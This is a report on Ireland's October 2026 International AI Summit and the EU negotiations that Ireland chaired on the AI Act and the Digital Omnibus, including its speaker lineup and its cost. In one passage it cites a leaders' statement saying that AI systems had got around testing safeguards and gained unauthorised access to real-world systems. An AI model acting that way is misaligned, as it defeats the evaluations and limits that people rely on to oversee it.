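# Ireland's International AI Summit in Dublin, October 2026

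## Ireland's EU presidency, the AI rules under negotiation, and its ties to technology companies

On 14 October 2026 the Irish government held the International AI Summit, a one-day, invitation-only conference at the Royal Dublin Society (RDS) in Dublin. Its theme was European competitiveness, and company executives filled most of the speaking slots. Ireland was just over halfway through a six-month term as chair of the Council of the European Union, where the governments of the 27 member states negotiate EU law. One of the bills before the Council covered how AI companies may use Europeans' personal data.

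### What a Council presidency can and cannot do

EU laws usually begin with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Council and the directly elected European Parliament each agree on a position, and negotiators from all three institutions then work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. The country that holds the Council presidency chairs the governments' discussions. Its officials set the agendas, write compromise drafts for the other governments to discuss, and represent the Council in the trilogues.

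Writing the draft gives the presidency some influence, because it chooses the starting point for negotiations. A June paper (Council of the EU, 2026) shows some of the presidency's routine work. Cyprus, which held the presidency before Ireland, set the order in which governments would discuss a bill on digital rules, starting with the Data Act (a law on access to data from connected devices), followed by online platforms and then cybersecurity.

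A presidency cannot decide alone. It negotiates with the Parliament under a mandate from the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, as another Council of the EU (2026) paper records for an unrelated law. Liberties, a European civil-liberties group, described the role as managerial in theory rather than decisive. Ireland steered the text of the data bill, but still needed enough other governments to support it when they settled their position in October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), published by the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org.

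Presidencies also host meetings and conferences, such as the RDS summit. Nothing said or signed there could by itself change EU law.

### The AI Act in autumn 2026

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. The law firm Cooley notes that it covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors anywhere in the world if they place AI on the EU market. The Act bans a short list of practices. It puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which may be stand-alone software for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, or AI built into a regulated product, such as a medical device. General-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants, have their own rules.

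Most duties for high-risk AI systems were to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, as the law firm White & Case explained in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for AI built into products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry.

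The EU's amendment to the AI Act did more than delay parts of it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, the amendment set delays of 16 months for stand-alone uses and 12 months for products, kept all duties already in force, and added two prohibited practices to the existing eight, with effect from 2 December 2026. It also gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises parts of the Act, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

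The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, about ten weeks before the summit. It can evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web, a technology news site, described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The powers cover Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which all make such models. All four were on the Dublin programme, according to Carolan (2026) in *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*.

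### The Digital Omnibus

The law that postponed the high-risk rules was one half of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. Lawfare, an American legal publication, traces the change in policy to a report that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the EU. Draghi found that Europe had fallen short in building an innovative technology economy, especially in cloud services, where American companies dominate. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) summed up the package's selling point as a saving of €5 billion by 2029.

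The package's two bills moved at very different speeds. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI bill on 7 May 2026 (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026), and the Parliament and ministers adopted it in June. Only formalities remained for that bill when Ireland took over the presidency on 1 July.

In October, Ireland was still chairing talks on the other bill, which the German press calls the Data Omnibus. It would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, as well as the ePrivacy Directive, which governs cookies, the Data Act, and the rules on reporting cyber incidents. Carolan wrote before the summit that Europe was entering the final stages of negotiating the Omnibus. The governments were entering the final stages of negotiating their own position, but the Parliament did not yet have one, and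 the trilogues could not start without it.

The governments changed much of what the Commission had proposed. *The Digital Omnibus*, by Loyens & Loeff, describes the Commission's GDPR text, and *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, by Rudl and White, covers the Council's October 2026 position.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as personal data | Data are not personal for a company that lacks reasonable means of identifying the person | Keep the present definition and add rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes) |
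| Training AI on personal data | Companies may rely on "legitimate interest" | Companies may rely on "legitimate interest", and people keep a right to object |
| Cookies | Sites must respect a choice that the user makes once, for instance in the browser | No browser setting; more kinds of cookie need no consent; sites wait four months before asking again |
| Reporting cyber incidents | A single EU portal | National entry points |

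The definition of personal data matters to AI developers because the GDPR covers only personal data. Under the Commission's wording, a company could have trained a model on coded records without being subject to the GDPR if it had no reasonable way of tracing them to individuals. Governments had opposed this since February, months before Ireland's term, and the Council ended up more protective than the Commission on this point. White reports that the EU's data-protection authorities also opposed the Commission's wording.

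AI training was the most contentious issue during Ireland's presidency. The GDPR requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, such as consent or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets a company use data without asking if it has a good enough reason and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. AI developers often rely on this ground already, though whether they may do so is legally disputed (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). The new article would amend the GDPR to explicitly permit them to rely on it.

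On 21 September noyb, the privacy organisation of the Austrian activist Max Schrems, published a leaked Irish draft of that article and criticised it in *KI* (2026). noyb says the draft would let companies use personal data for AI as a general rule, without weighing interests case by case. It says this would cover people who had never been customers of an AI company, and things they had typed into social networks decades ago. Schrems called this the "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The Irish Times reported the warning the same day in *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

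Ireland's responsibility for this is less clear than the headlines suggested. The idea of the article came from the Commission. noyb itself reported that Germany and other large member states applauded the draft, and that Germany wanted to go further and limit people's rights to information and to the correction of false data. On 6 October, eight days before the summit, the governments were close to agreeing on the AI permission, but the camps in the Parliament were far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026).

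The governments settled their position on 21 October, a week after the summit, and the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl notes that the governments also want the Commission to report on whether the duties are proportionate for small and medium-sized businesses. noyb repeated its charge in *AI* (2026), this time against the member states collectively. The article's effect depends largely on how regulators and courts would read it. If companies must still weigh their interest against people's rights in each case, it mostly confirms what developers do now. If the permission applies by default, the burden moves to individuals, who would have to find out that a company holds their data before they could object.

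None of this is law yet. Michael McGrath, Ireland's EU commissioner, whose portfolio includes justice and consumer protection, said in Brussels in November that he would ideally like the Parliament to settle its position in the first quarter of 2027. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, expected the Parliament to miss its February target. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) reported both remarks on 23 November, when trilogues had not yet begun. In December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv wrote in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament had paused its talks because of a split inside its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. Ireland will therefore almost certainly hand over the presidency at the end of the year with the governments' position agreed but the final text still to be negotiated.

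### Simplification or deregulation

Supporters of the Omnibus argue mainly that it would help smaller companies. An opinion article on Euronews (2026) argued in April that large companies, most of them not European, have the resources to deal with national data authorities and even to challenge the EU's data-protection board, while small ones struggle with rules that differ from country to country. McGrath says the Commission wants less duplication and more legal certainty without lowering any standard. In a letter of September 2026, which the Hungarian technology association IVSZ published as *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), industry groups complained of overlap between the GDPR, the AI Act and several cybersecurity laws and asked governments to strengthen Ireland's revised compromise.

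Some critics think the reform too timid. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and objects that the amendments postpone them without fixing them. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog, made a related objection to the data bill. Its writers expect the same authorities that read the GDPR broadly to read the new exemptions narrowly.

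Opponents say the package is deregulation under a friendlier name. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that opposed the package throughout, criticised its content, weak evidence and rushed process in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). People closer to the negotiations shared the complaint about process. One of the European Parliament's two co-rapporteurs, who led its work on the AI amendments, wrote in *Ireland's digital moment*, published in The Parliament, that the Commission had produced no impact assessment, and that the result of such bills "is not always simpler — sometimes it is just weaker". Germany, which favoured looser rules on AI training, asked for an impact assessment of the cookie changes. The case for the package would be stronger if the Commission had assessed its impact first.

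Both camps claim to speak for small European companies. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued in *Digital Omnibus proposals keep protections under GDPR and uphold the AI Act* (2025) that the changes could help non-European technology giants strengthen their hold on the market at the expense of European start-ups. The two claims are compatible because they concern different parts of the package. Companies without a legal department benefit most from fewer forms and shorter record-keeping duties, while permission to train AI on personal data is most valuable to companies that have spent twenty years collecting it.

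*A Digital Omnibus*, a study for the European Parliament by Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026), separates administrative simplification from changes to safeguards. That distinction is more useful for understanding the dispute than asking whether the Omnibus as a whole is good for business. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the reform too slow, while rights groups said it went too far.

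### Ireland's economic stake

Ireland depends on American technology companies more than most EU member states do. Microsoft and Apple alone paid about 40% of its corporation tax in 2025, according to Carolan, who cites the Irish broadcaster RTÉ's coverage of the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the official budget watchdog. The week before the summit, the government announced a budget for 2027 with income-tax cuts, higher welfare payments and help with energy bills. The Council warned that such measures deepen the state's dependence on "high-risk corporation tax". Carolan adds that valuable tax schemes run out by 2030, after which Ireland may be less attractive to American companies.

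Data centres are a more physical tie between Ireland and the same companies. The main figures come from two official sources and appear in Kitson (2026), *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence*, a column on the Irish site TechCentral.ie. Its standfirst credits the argument to Marie Boran.

- The consultancy KPMG, in a report for the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, counted 72 working data-centre buildings with 1,543 megawatts of installed computing capacity. About 88% of that capacity, or some 1,360 megawatts, stood on nine "hyperscale" sites, the very large kind that cloud companies run. KPMG's examples of operators are Amazon Web Services, Meta, Google and Microsoft.
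- The Central Statistics Office found that data centres used 23% of all metered electricity in 2025, against 28% for every home in the country combined.

Electricity demand is expected to grow. KPMG counted another 300 megawatts of grid connections under contract to 2030 and 1.4 gigawatts at earlier stages. It also cited an estimate by EirGrid, the grid operator, of 5.8 gigawatts of extra demand by 2040.

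These numbers are in tension with "digital sovereignty", the aim of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology suppliers. People use the term for quite different policies. Carolan describes an EU effort to support European rivals to American and Chinese industry. Earlier in 2026, the Cypriot presidency said that streamlining the AI rules was "essential for ensuring the EU's digital sovereignty", in a statement that a transatlantic business chamber reposted as *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*. Supporting European rivals costs public money and may mean buying less from American companies, whereas simpler rules help every company that sells in Europe, including American ones.

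The TechCentral column applies a stricter test based on who can access the data. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can order American providers to hand over data in their control wherever the servers are, so a data centre in north Dublin gives Europe little independence if an American company runs it. KPMG's report does not address this question because its scope excluded the risks of foreign ownership.

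Most of the EU's effort to build independent computing capacity is outside Ireland. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, has put AI factories in Finland, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden and other countries. These are EU-backed centres that give companies and researchers access to a supercomputer and help in using it. Ireland has an "antenna", a smaller site that complements the factories.

A week before the summit, The Brussels Times asked in *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) whether Ireland, with a stake of this size, could fairly chair the talks on AI companies' use of data. It described Irish policymakers and diplomats attending a reception that Google gave in Brussels to mark the presidency, while protesters across the street held placards that read "Shame on Ireland". Before the term began, Liberties thought Ireland might either push through aggressive changes to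 the GDPR, in keeping with what the group calls its lax enforcement of that law, or keep a low profile to clean up its image as a haven for Big Tech.

The outcome fits neither forecast well. The Council kept the definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. It dropped the browser setting for cookies, but France and Germany had opposed that proposal. The Commission proposed the permission for AI training, the part most useful to the companies in Dublin, and it had wide support among governments. Ireland had an obvious interest in the result, and its officials wrote the September draft that caused the alarm. The public record does not show that a different chair would have produced a very different text.

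### The September 2026 statement on frontier AI

The Irish government had taken a firmer public line on safety. On 22 September, three weeks before the summit, the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint statement by national leaders during the UN General Assembly in New York. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited security flaws and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. NewsIreland.EU printed the full text in *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026).

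The leaders asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also said UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross agreed levels of capability. The statement is not binding, and its call to "explore creating" an institution is cautious, but mandatory testing would go further than the voluntary commitments on which governments have often relied.

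Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported that 21 countries and the European Commission had signed the statement. Earlier that day, NewsIreland.EU had listed 20 countries and the Commission, and the list remained open to others. The signatories included Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The United States and China, which build most of the leading models, had not signed, nor had the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India.

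The US government preferred to make agreements directly with companies. Carolan reports that the White House had announced a voluntary safety agreement with six American AI and chip companies, five of which were due to appear on stage in Dublin.

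## Planning the summit: aims, programme, guests and cost

The plan for an Irish summit was more than a year old by then. Niamh Smyth, the first Irish minister with a formal brief for AI, was due to present it to the Irish parliament's committee on AI on 8 July 2025. IrishCentral, a news site for the Irish diaspora, expected the proposal to centre on "ethical guardrails", and the AI Act's treatment of biometric identification was a likely topic. The government eventually held a conference mainly on business competitiveness, with governance as a secondary subject.

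### The organisers and their advisers

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment ran the summit. Peter Burke heads the department, and Smyth is a junior minister there, responsible for AI and trade promotion. Two state agencies helped with the agenda and speakers: IDA Ireland, which attracts foreign investment, and Enterprise Ireland, which helps Irish companies grow and export. The European Commission was a partner because the summit opened European AI Innovation Month, a joint programme of the Commission and the Irish presidency.

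Much of what is known about the preparations comes from the minutes of the Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum, which advises the department and consists mostly of companies and business associations. Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Stripe and Johnson & Johnson attend, as does the employers' organisation Ibec. Smyth gave members the summit's date almost exactly a year ahead, according to the minutes published as *Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum 15 October 2025* (2025). One member asked whether the forum could contribute to organising the summit. Scale Ireland, which represents start-ups, asked whether Irish start-ups would feature strongly. Smyth also thanked members for their input to a paper in which Ireland urged the Commission to simplify EU digital rules.

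Forum members proposed in January to contribute to and take part in the summit, according to *Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum 15 January 2026* (2026). Officials then expected it to be one of the largest events of the presidency but had not confirmed a venue. The members offered their help again in April, and the department replied that the organising team would contact them if it needed support, according to *Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum 15 April 2026* (2026).

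All six multinationals later had speakers on the agenda. The minutes do not show forum members choosing speakers, and the organisers of a business conference on AI would probably have invited most of these companies anyway. But the companies had early and regular access to the people planning the event. No trade union or human-rights body is on the attendance lists of the three meetings.

### What the summit was for

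The department changed the theme twice. In January it was "Enabling AI to Power Innovation Led Growth in Europe". In March the department formally announced the event in *Ireland's International AI Summit will officially launch European AI Innovation Month*, with the theme "Enabling AI to Power European Growth". In April the department's *Harnessing AI* (2026) gave the final version, "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness", and named the RDS as the venue.

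All three versions were about the economy. If the government ever intended a summit on ethical guardrails, it had dropped the idea by January. But IrishCentral's article previewed a committee meeting and did not quote Smyth on the subject, so it is weak evidence of her original plan.

The ministers also wanted to promote Ireland. Burke said in March that the summit would show Irish leadership in using AI and attract more investment. Smyth described Ireland as a "bridge between Europe and the global tech sector" and hoped the event would make it a hub for the next generation of technology. In July the department called the summit a defining feature of the presidency, in a list of priorities that also included less regulation and more support for small companies.

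In its case for Ireland as host, the Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit 2026* mentions that 16 of the world's top 20 technology companies and eight leading providers of general-purpose models have their main EU establishment in the country. Under the GDPR, the data protection authority in the country of a company's main establishment usually leads its supervision across the EU. Ireland was therefore often seeking investment from companies whose use of personal data it had to supervise.

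On the eve of the summit, Smyth also hoped that small Irish businesses would come away understanding how AI could benefit them, according to *International AI Summit in Dublin* (2026), in the Anglo Celt, a regional newspaper. They would be able to meet some of the largest AI developers and hear from Enterprise Ireland about funding. She acknowledged that some people feared for their jobs, but hoped that AI would create new ones, and pointed to €150 million in the budget for training in AI and digital skills.

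### The three themes

The department's *International AI Summit* website divided the programme into three themes.

**Applied AI and sectoral value creation** covered the use of existing AI in particular industries rather than research into new models. The website listed healthcare, life sciences, financial services, manufacturing, agriculture and public services. In April, the department's officials told the advisory forum that they were writing a strategy for AI adoption in selected sectors and intended to launch it at the summit. They argued that companies in the same sector have similar problems and need similar skills, so the state can speed up adoption by helping them together.

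**Infrastructure: building Europe's AI capacity** covered computing power, semiconductors, digital connections and sustainable energy. The department also included quantum technologies, an experimental approach to computing that could eventually solve some problems far faster than ordinary machines. Energy was an awkward subject for the hosts because data centres already use so much of Ireland's electricity.

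**The AI opportunity ahead** covered newer developments, including agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and combinations of AI with quantum computing. The department also classed AI's effect on jobs, which it called "workforce transformation", as part of this opportunity.

### Trustworthy governance as a competitive advantage

Three further subjects were to run through the whole programme: collaboration, skills, and what the department called "trustworthy AI governance as a competitiveness advantage".

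The ministers stated each part of the argument but never set it out in full. The argument is that people and businesses are slow to adopt AI they do not trust, so rules that protect them make them more willing to use it. Wider use raises productivity, and Europe can then sell AI with a reputation for being responsible. Martin, the Taoiseach, made the last point in June, when he said that Europe could lead the world in responsible AI by combining innovation with democratic values and public trust. The department made a national version of the argument in October 2025, when it told the advisory forum that Ireland would position itself as the best location for developing responsible AI, with a new AI Office of Ireland as the focal point.

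This is a reasonable case for regulation as long as safeguards also help sales. It is less useful when the two conflict, as they did in the talks Ireland was chairing on the use of personal data to train AI. A company may gain from a weaker safeguard even if the public trusts it less. On its *International AI Summit* page, the Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union referred to a regulatory environment that "promotes innovation while safeguarding citizens and values", but did not say how to choose between the two.

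Deirdre Malone, director of the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, an independent public body, wrote to the department on 17 April to ask that the programme include discussion of fundamental rights and equality. She had received no reply when she wrote again on 15 June, in *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme* (2026). Malone welcomed the references to trustworthy AI but found nothing about fundamental rights in the material published so far, and she offered to help with the programme. She addressed the June letter to Jean Carberry, an official who had attended the advisory forum's meeting two days before Malone's first letter.

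Trust is useful to a company because it brings in customers, but a person's right not to suffer discrimination by an automated system applies even if respecting it doesn't benefit the company.

### The speakers and the agenda

The government planned a day of ministerial addresses, keynote speeches, panels, on-stage interviews and sessions on individual sectors. It was to run from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m., according to *International AI Summit 2026* (Santini, 2026), a listing on an EU website about digital skills.

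*First look at speakers for International AI Summit 2026* (2026), the department's statement of 4 June, named five guest speakers: Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and executives from Qualcomm, Zalando, Stripe and Kerry Group. By September the summit website listed two EU commissioners and 22 company executives as speakers, besides the Irish ministers.

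| Group | Speakers listed in September |
|---|---|
| European Commission | Henna Virkkunen, Michael McGrath |
| American technology companies | Brad Smith (Microsoft), Sarah Friar (OpenAI), Cristiano Amon (Qualcomm), Vincent Roche (Analog Devices), Robin Colwell (Intel), Francine Katsoudas (Cisco), Joanne Wright (IBM), Robin Washington (Salesforce), Amit Zavery (ServiceNow) |
| Irish technology companies, and Stripe, the Irish-American payments company | Eileen O'Mara (Stripe), Dorothy Creaven (Jentic), Jason Lynch (Equal1), Donal O'Shea (Deciphex), Niall Twomey (Fenergo) |
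| Other European technology companies | Philipp Herzig (SAP), Jarek Kutylowski (DeepL), Jenny Lindqvist (Ericsson), Robert Gentz (Zalando) |
| Companies in other industries | Edmond Scanlon (Kerry Group, food), Eddie Wilson (Ryanair), Sid Thekkepat (Novartis, medicines), Eoin Vaughan (Mercury Engineering) |

Google, Anthropic, Mistral and several other well-known AI companies were still missing from that list, though they were on the agenda that Carolan analysed on 9 October.

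The October agenda had Martin and Virkkunen opening the summit. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was the morning's keynote speaker, and Smyth introduced him, as Carolan (2026) reported in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash*. Mairead McGuinness, a former Irish EU commissioner, chaired a morning discussion among leaders of European companies, including Siemens, Zalando and Ericsson.

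Google and OpenAI also had prominent slots. Meta, IBM, Intel, Nvidia, Amazon, Anthropic and AMD appeared on panels, and the larger companies with European founders included Stripe, SAP and Mistral.

The panel on health, one of the department's chosen sectors, was called "AI Transforming Health: From Discovery to Patient Care". The speakers came from three pharmaceutical companies, Johnson & Johnson, Novartis and Sanofi, and from Nuritas, an Irish company that uses AI to discover peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins). Nobody on the panel represented patients or a health authority. The speakers could explain how AI helps to find a medicine, but someone from a hospital would have known more about using AI in patient care, the other subject in the panel's title.

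A trade unionist who was added to the programme late shared a ten-minute session, "The Changing World of Work", with an employers' group.

The final agenda had a narrower range of speakers than the government had first described. In March the department promised that participants would include heads of government and academics, and the government's event page mentioned academic experts on the panels. Martin was the only head of government with a speaking slot, and no academics had one. Executives held 37 of the 45 slots, and nobody who ran a hospital or another public service had one, although public services were among the sectors in the first theme.

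Smaller companies had a better chance of a place in the exhibition, the "Innovation Spotlight", than on the stage. The department opened applications on 4 June to start-ups, small and medium-sized businesses and multinationals, and Smyth urged Irish companies to apply. The exhibition offered them an audience of policymakers, business leaders, investors and journalists. Multinationals exhibited too, and Carolan saw Meta's smart glasses alongside robots and quantum-computing equipment.

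### Guests and invitations

In March the department expected "over a thousand" people. On 4 June it raised its forecast to 1,500, describing the guests as Irish, European and international chief executives, investors, multinationals, public-sector leaders and media. Carolan's forecast five days before the event was still about 1,500.

Attendance was by invitation only, but the public could watch a live stream. The government also invited politicians from abroad. In July Burke and Smyth (2026) sent a joint invitation to a minister in Estonia, which keeps the letter in its public record of official correspondence. The letter opens "Dear Minister", and other governments probably received the same one.

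The government did not publish the guest list. Carolan expected at least three EU commissioners, four Irish ministers and an unknown number of European officials. Officials had other reasons to be in Ireland that week. EU telecoms ministers were to meet informally in Limerick on 12 October, and the board that oversees the EU's digital targets was to meet in Dublin on 15 October. The EU's network of digital ambassadors was to meet there the day after the summit.

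It is not unusual to limit an event like this to invited guests, and security alone would be a reason. Withholding the guests' names is harder to justify, because the public cannot tell which lobbyists and officials had the chance to meet there while the data bill was being negotiated.

### Cost

The government allocated €341,000 to the summit from the state's budget for the presidency. Carolan reported that the figure became public in late September through a parliamentary question from Sinéad Gibney, a Social Democrats member of parliament. Two state agencies also contributed, but the government did not disclose how much. Carolan does not name the agencies, but they were most likely IDA Ireland and Enterprise Ireland, which had worked on the agenda.

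The known sum of €341,000 comes to about €227 for each of the 1,500 guests, not counting what the agencies paid. The €341,000 was allocated before the event, and the department may have spent a different amount. The government does not appear to have published a final total.

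## The dispute over who would speak, July to October 2026

The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) had made requests to the government about the summit's speakers as well as its subjects. In April, in IHREC's *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* (2026), Malone wrote that the speakers and panellists should include experts in human rights and equality, and offered to suggest names. IHREC's chief commissioner, Liam Herrick, had written separately to Smyth to propose a meeting that would cover the summit. The commission also has an official role under the AI Act, which entitles certain public bodies to see documents about high-risk systems when they need them to protect fundamental rights.

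The commission made its case by letter to the department. In July the trade unions made theirs in public.

### The unions' complaint

The Financial Services Union (FSU) represents about 10,000 workers in Ireland's financial sector. On 16 July it called on the government to invite trade unions to contribute to the summit (Financial Services Union, 2026). Its general secretary, John O'Connell, was responding to another announcement of technology executives who would attend. According to O'Connell, Smyth had said that people from government, industry and research would discuss the future of AI in the workplace. He objected that this left out the employees whose jobs were at risk, and asked her to let unions "attend and participate fully". RTÉ reported the unions' demand the next day, in a story that Carolan cites.

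O'Connell also argued that his union knew the subject. It had taken part in EU-level talks in which banks and unions agreed principles on AI, and had published research on AI at work with TASC, an Irish think tank. It also had an agreement with a large employer, Bank of Ireland. In March 2025 the bank promised the union not to use AI in employment decisions, to put retraining ahead of redundancies, and to keep people in charge of decisions, according to *How banking sector workers in Ireland won AI protections*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI. Gareth Murphy, the union's head of industrial relations, told Partnership on AI that both sides' uncertainty about the technology had helped them find common ground.

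That agreement fitted the government's case for the summit, which was that people take up AI more readily when they trust it. The programme was to cover financial services, so the FSU could have described the terms on which one bank's staff had accepted the technology. The promises date from early 2025 and will face a harder test if AI can do much more of the bank's work. Whether they would hold then would have been a good question for a panel.

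Two days before the summit, Kevin Callinan, general secretary of the public-service union Fórsa, made a similar complaint about the AI strategy of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service. He said that 30 organisations had contributed to the strategy and none represented workers, according to The Irish Times' *Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit* (2026). If he is right, the summit's organisers were following a habit of the Irish state, and an oversight by one department is a less likely explanation.

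Callinan added that Fórsa did not oppose AI outright. The Irish Congress of Trade Unions, the unions' umbrella body, was even more wary of sounding alarmist. It planned to warn politicians the week after the summit that "catastrophising" about job losses would undermine attempts to improve job quality, according to The Irish Times' *Union boss set to warn politicians on hazard of mishandling artificial intelligence* (2026). Its general secretary, Owen Reidy, wanted workers to have a central role as workplaces changed. These leaders wanted a say in how employers introduced AI, which a business conference could have accommodated without much trouble.

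### The committee hearing and the added speaker

The government had not yet met that demand by early September. On 4 September, the Communications Workers' Union (CWU) told its members in *GSG 26-26 Workers’ AI Counter Summit* (2026) that the Dublin summit had no worker representatives. By then, the union was organising its own event for the weekend before the summit.

Members of parliament then took up the complaint at a committee hearing a few weeks before the summit, challenging the minister in charge about the lack of worker representation. The organisers afterwards added a CWU speaker. Carolan reported this on the day of the summit, in the main public account of how the speaker came to be added. Her article does not name the committee or the minister, or give the minister's answer.

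The committee was most likely the Irish parliament's committee on AI, and the minister was probably Smyth. Carolan describes Sinéad Gibney, the Social Democrat who asked what the summit cost, as a member of the committee, and Finnerty (2025) reports in *Government not taking AI threat seriously, says Gibney* that she sat on the AI committee. Gibney had been making a similar argument since September 2025, when she welcomed the plan for an AI office but said the government's account of AI "only has time for innovation and advantages for business".

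The committee as a whole was friendlier to industry than that quotation suggests. In an article for The Journal, an Irish news site, it supported regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI products under a regulator's supervision. It also said it wanted the summit to discuss how to use AI ethically for the benefit of all citizens and how to close digital divides. The committee therefore had its own reason to be disappointed in the programme, apart from any sympathy with the unions.

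The FSU gave a different account of how the unions got in. Financial Services Union's *FSU will attend the EU AI Conference after securing union participation* (2026), published the day before the summit, announced that the union would attend after lobbying the government and meeting Smyth. The title refers to the International AI Summit as the "EU AI Conference". The union had secured a delegate's place, so it could talk to people in the hall but not speak on stage. O'Connell said, "Unions should not have to lobby Government to receive an invite", and called for employers to introduce AI only through collective bargaining.

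Both accounts may be true. The CWU was on the agenda by 9 October, so the organisers added its speaker within the five weeks after its circular. During that time they were under pressure from parliament and probably from the FSU, which said that in September it had criticised the lack of union involvement. Carolan's explanation is more specific, because it links the added speaker to a particular event. But the lawmakers were repeating a complaint that the unions had made public two months earlier.

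The government does not seem to have explained why it chose the CWU. Whatever else was wrong with the invitation, the organisers did not pick an uncritical union. The CWU's branch for technology workers had promised that its own event would counter the "wild claims and hype-manufacturing" around AI, according to Irish Tech News' *Workers Against Slopaganda, Workers’ AI Counter-Summit*.

The CWU shared a ten-minute session, "The Changing World of Work", with Technology Ireland, which represents technology employers and belongs to the employers' organisation Ibec. If the two speakers divided the time equally, the union had five minutes in a day that was due to last seven hours. That is enough time to state a position, but hardly enough to explain how an agreement like the one at Bank of Ireland works.

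The organisers gave employers and employees a speaker each on the subject of work, but the health panel had three drug companies and Nuritas, with no patient or health authority to answer them. The HSE was an obvious candidate because it had its own AI strategy, which it would have had to defend in front of companies that hope to sell to it. The unions probably got a speaker because they had complained in public and had the support of members of parliament. The human rights commission had asked earlier and offered more help, but it had neither advantage and got no speaker.

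### Counting the speakers

Critics of the summit could cite a count by Tech Policy Press, the American non-profit publication for which Carolan writes. The publication sorted 45 speaking slots on the official agenda by whom the speaker represented. Executives of companies or business groups held 37 of them, or 82%.

The summit's website allows a rough check. In September it listed 24 speakers and showed the Taoiseach and two other ministers separately as hosts. The total is 27 if the hosts are counted as speakers.

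| Whom the speaker represented | Website, September | Agenda, October (Carolan's count) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and business groups | 22 (81%) | 37 (82%) |
| European Commission | 2 (7%) | 3 (7%) |
| Irish government | 3 (11%) | 4 (9%) |
| Trade unions | 0 | 1 (2%) |
| Civil-society groups | 0 | 0 |
| Academics | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 45 |

The two shares are almost the same, so Carolan's result is unlikely to depend on how she classified a few doubtful cases. The table also shows that the unions gained little compared with business. Between the two dates the programme gained a net 18 places, 15 of which went to business. The comparison is inexact because the website listed people and the agenda listed slots, and one person can hold two slots. Even so, the complaints of July and September added one speaker to the programme without slowing the growth in the number of executives.

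The absence of academics is the hardest to explain. In July Smyth had reportedly promised, without anyone having to lobby for it, that researchers would be on the panels about work. Irish universities could easily have supplied a speaker with no product to sell.

A count of slots shows who got onto the stage but little about how much they could do there. It gives a keynote by Microsoft's president the same weight as half of a ten-minute session. The CWU had about 2% of the slots but closer to 1% of the time. The count also seems to leave out the people who chaired the discussions. McGuinness, who chaired one of the main panels, fits none of Carolan's categories. A good chair can ask the questions an absent critic would have asked, so this omission makes the programme look slightly more one-sided than it was.

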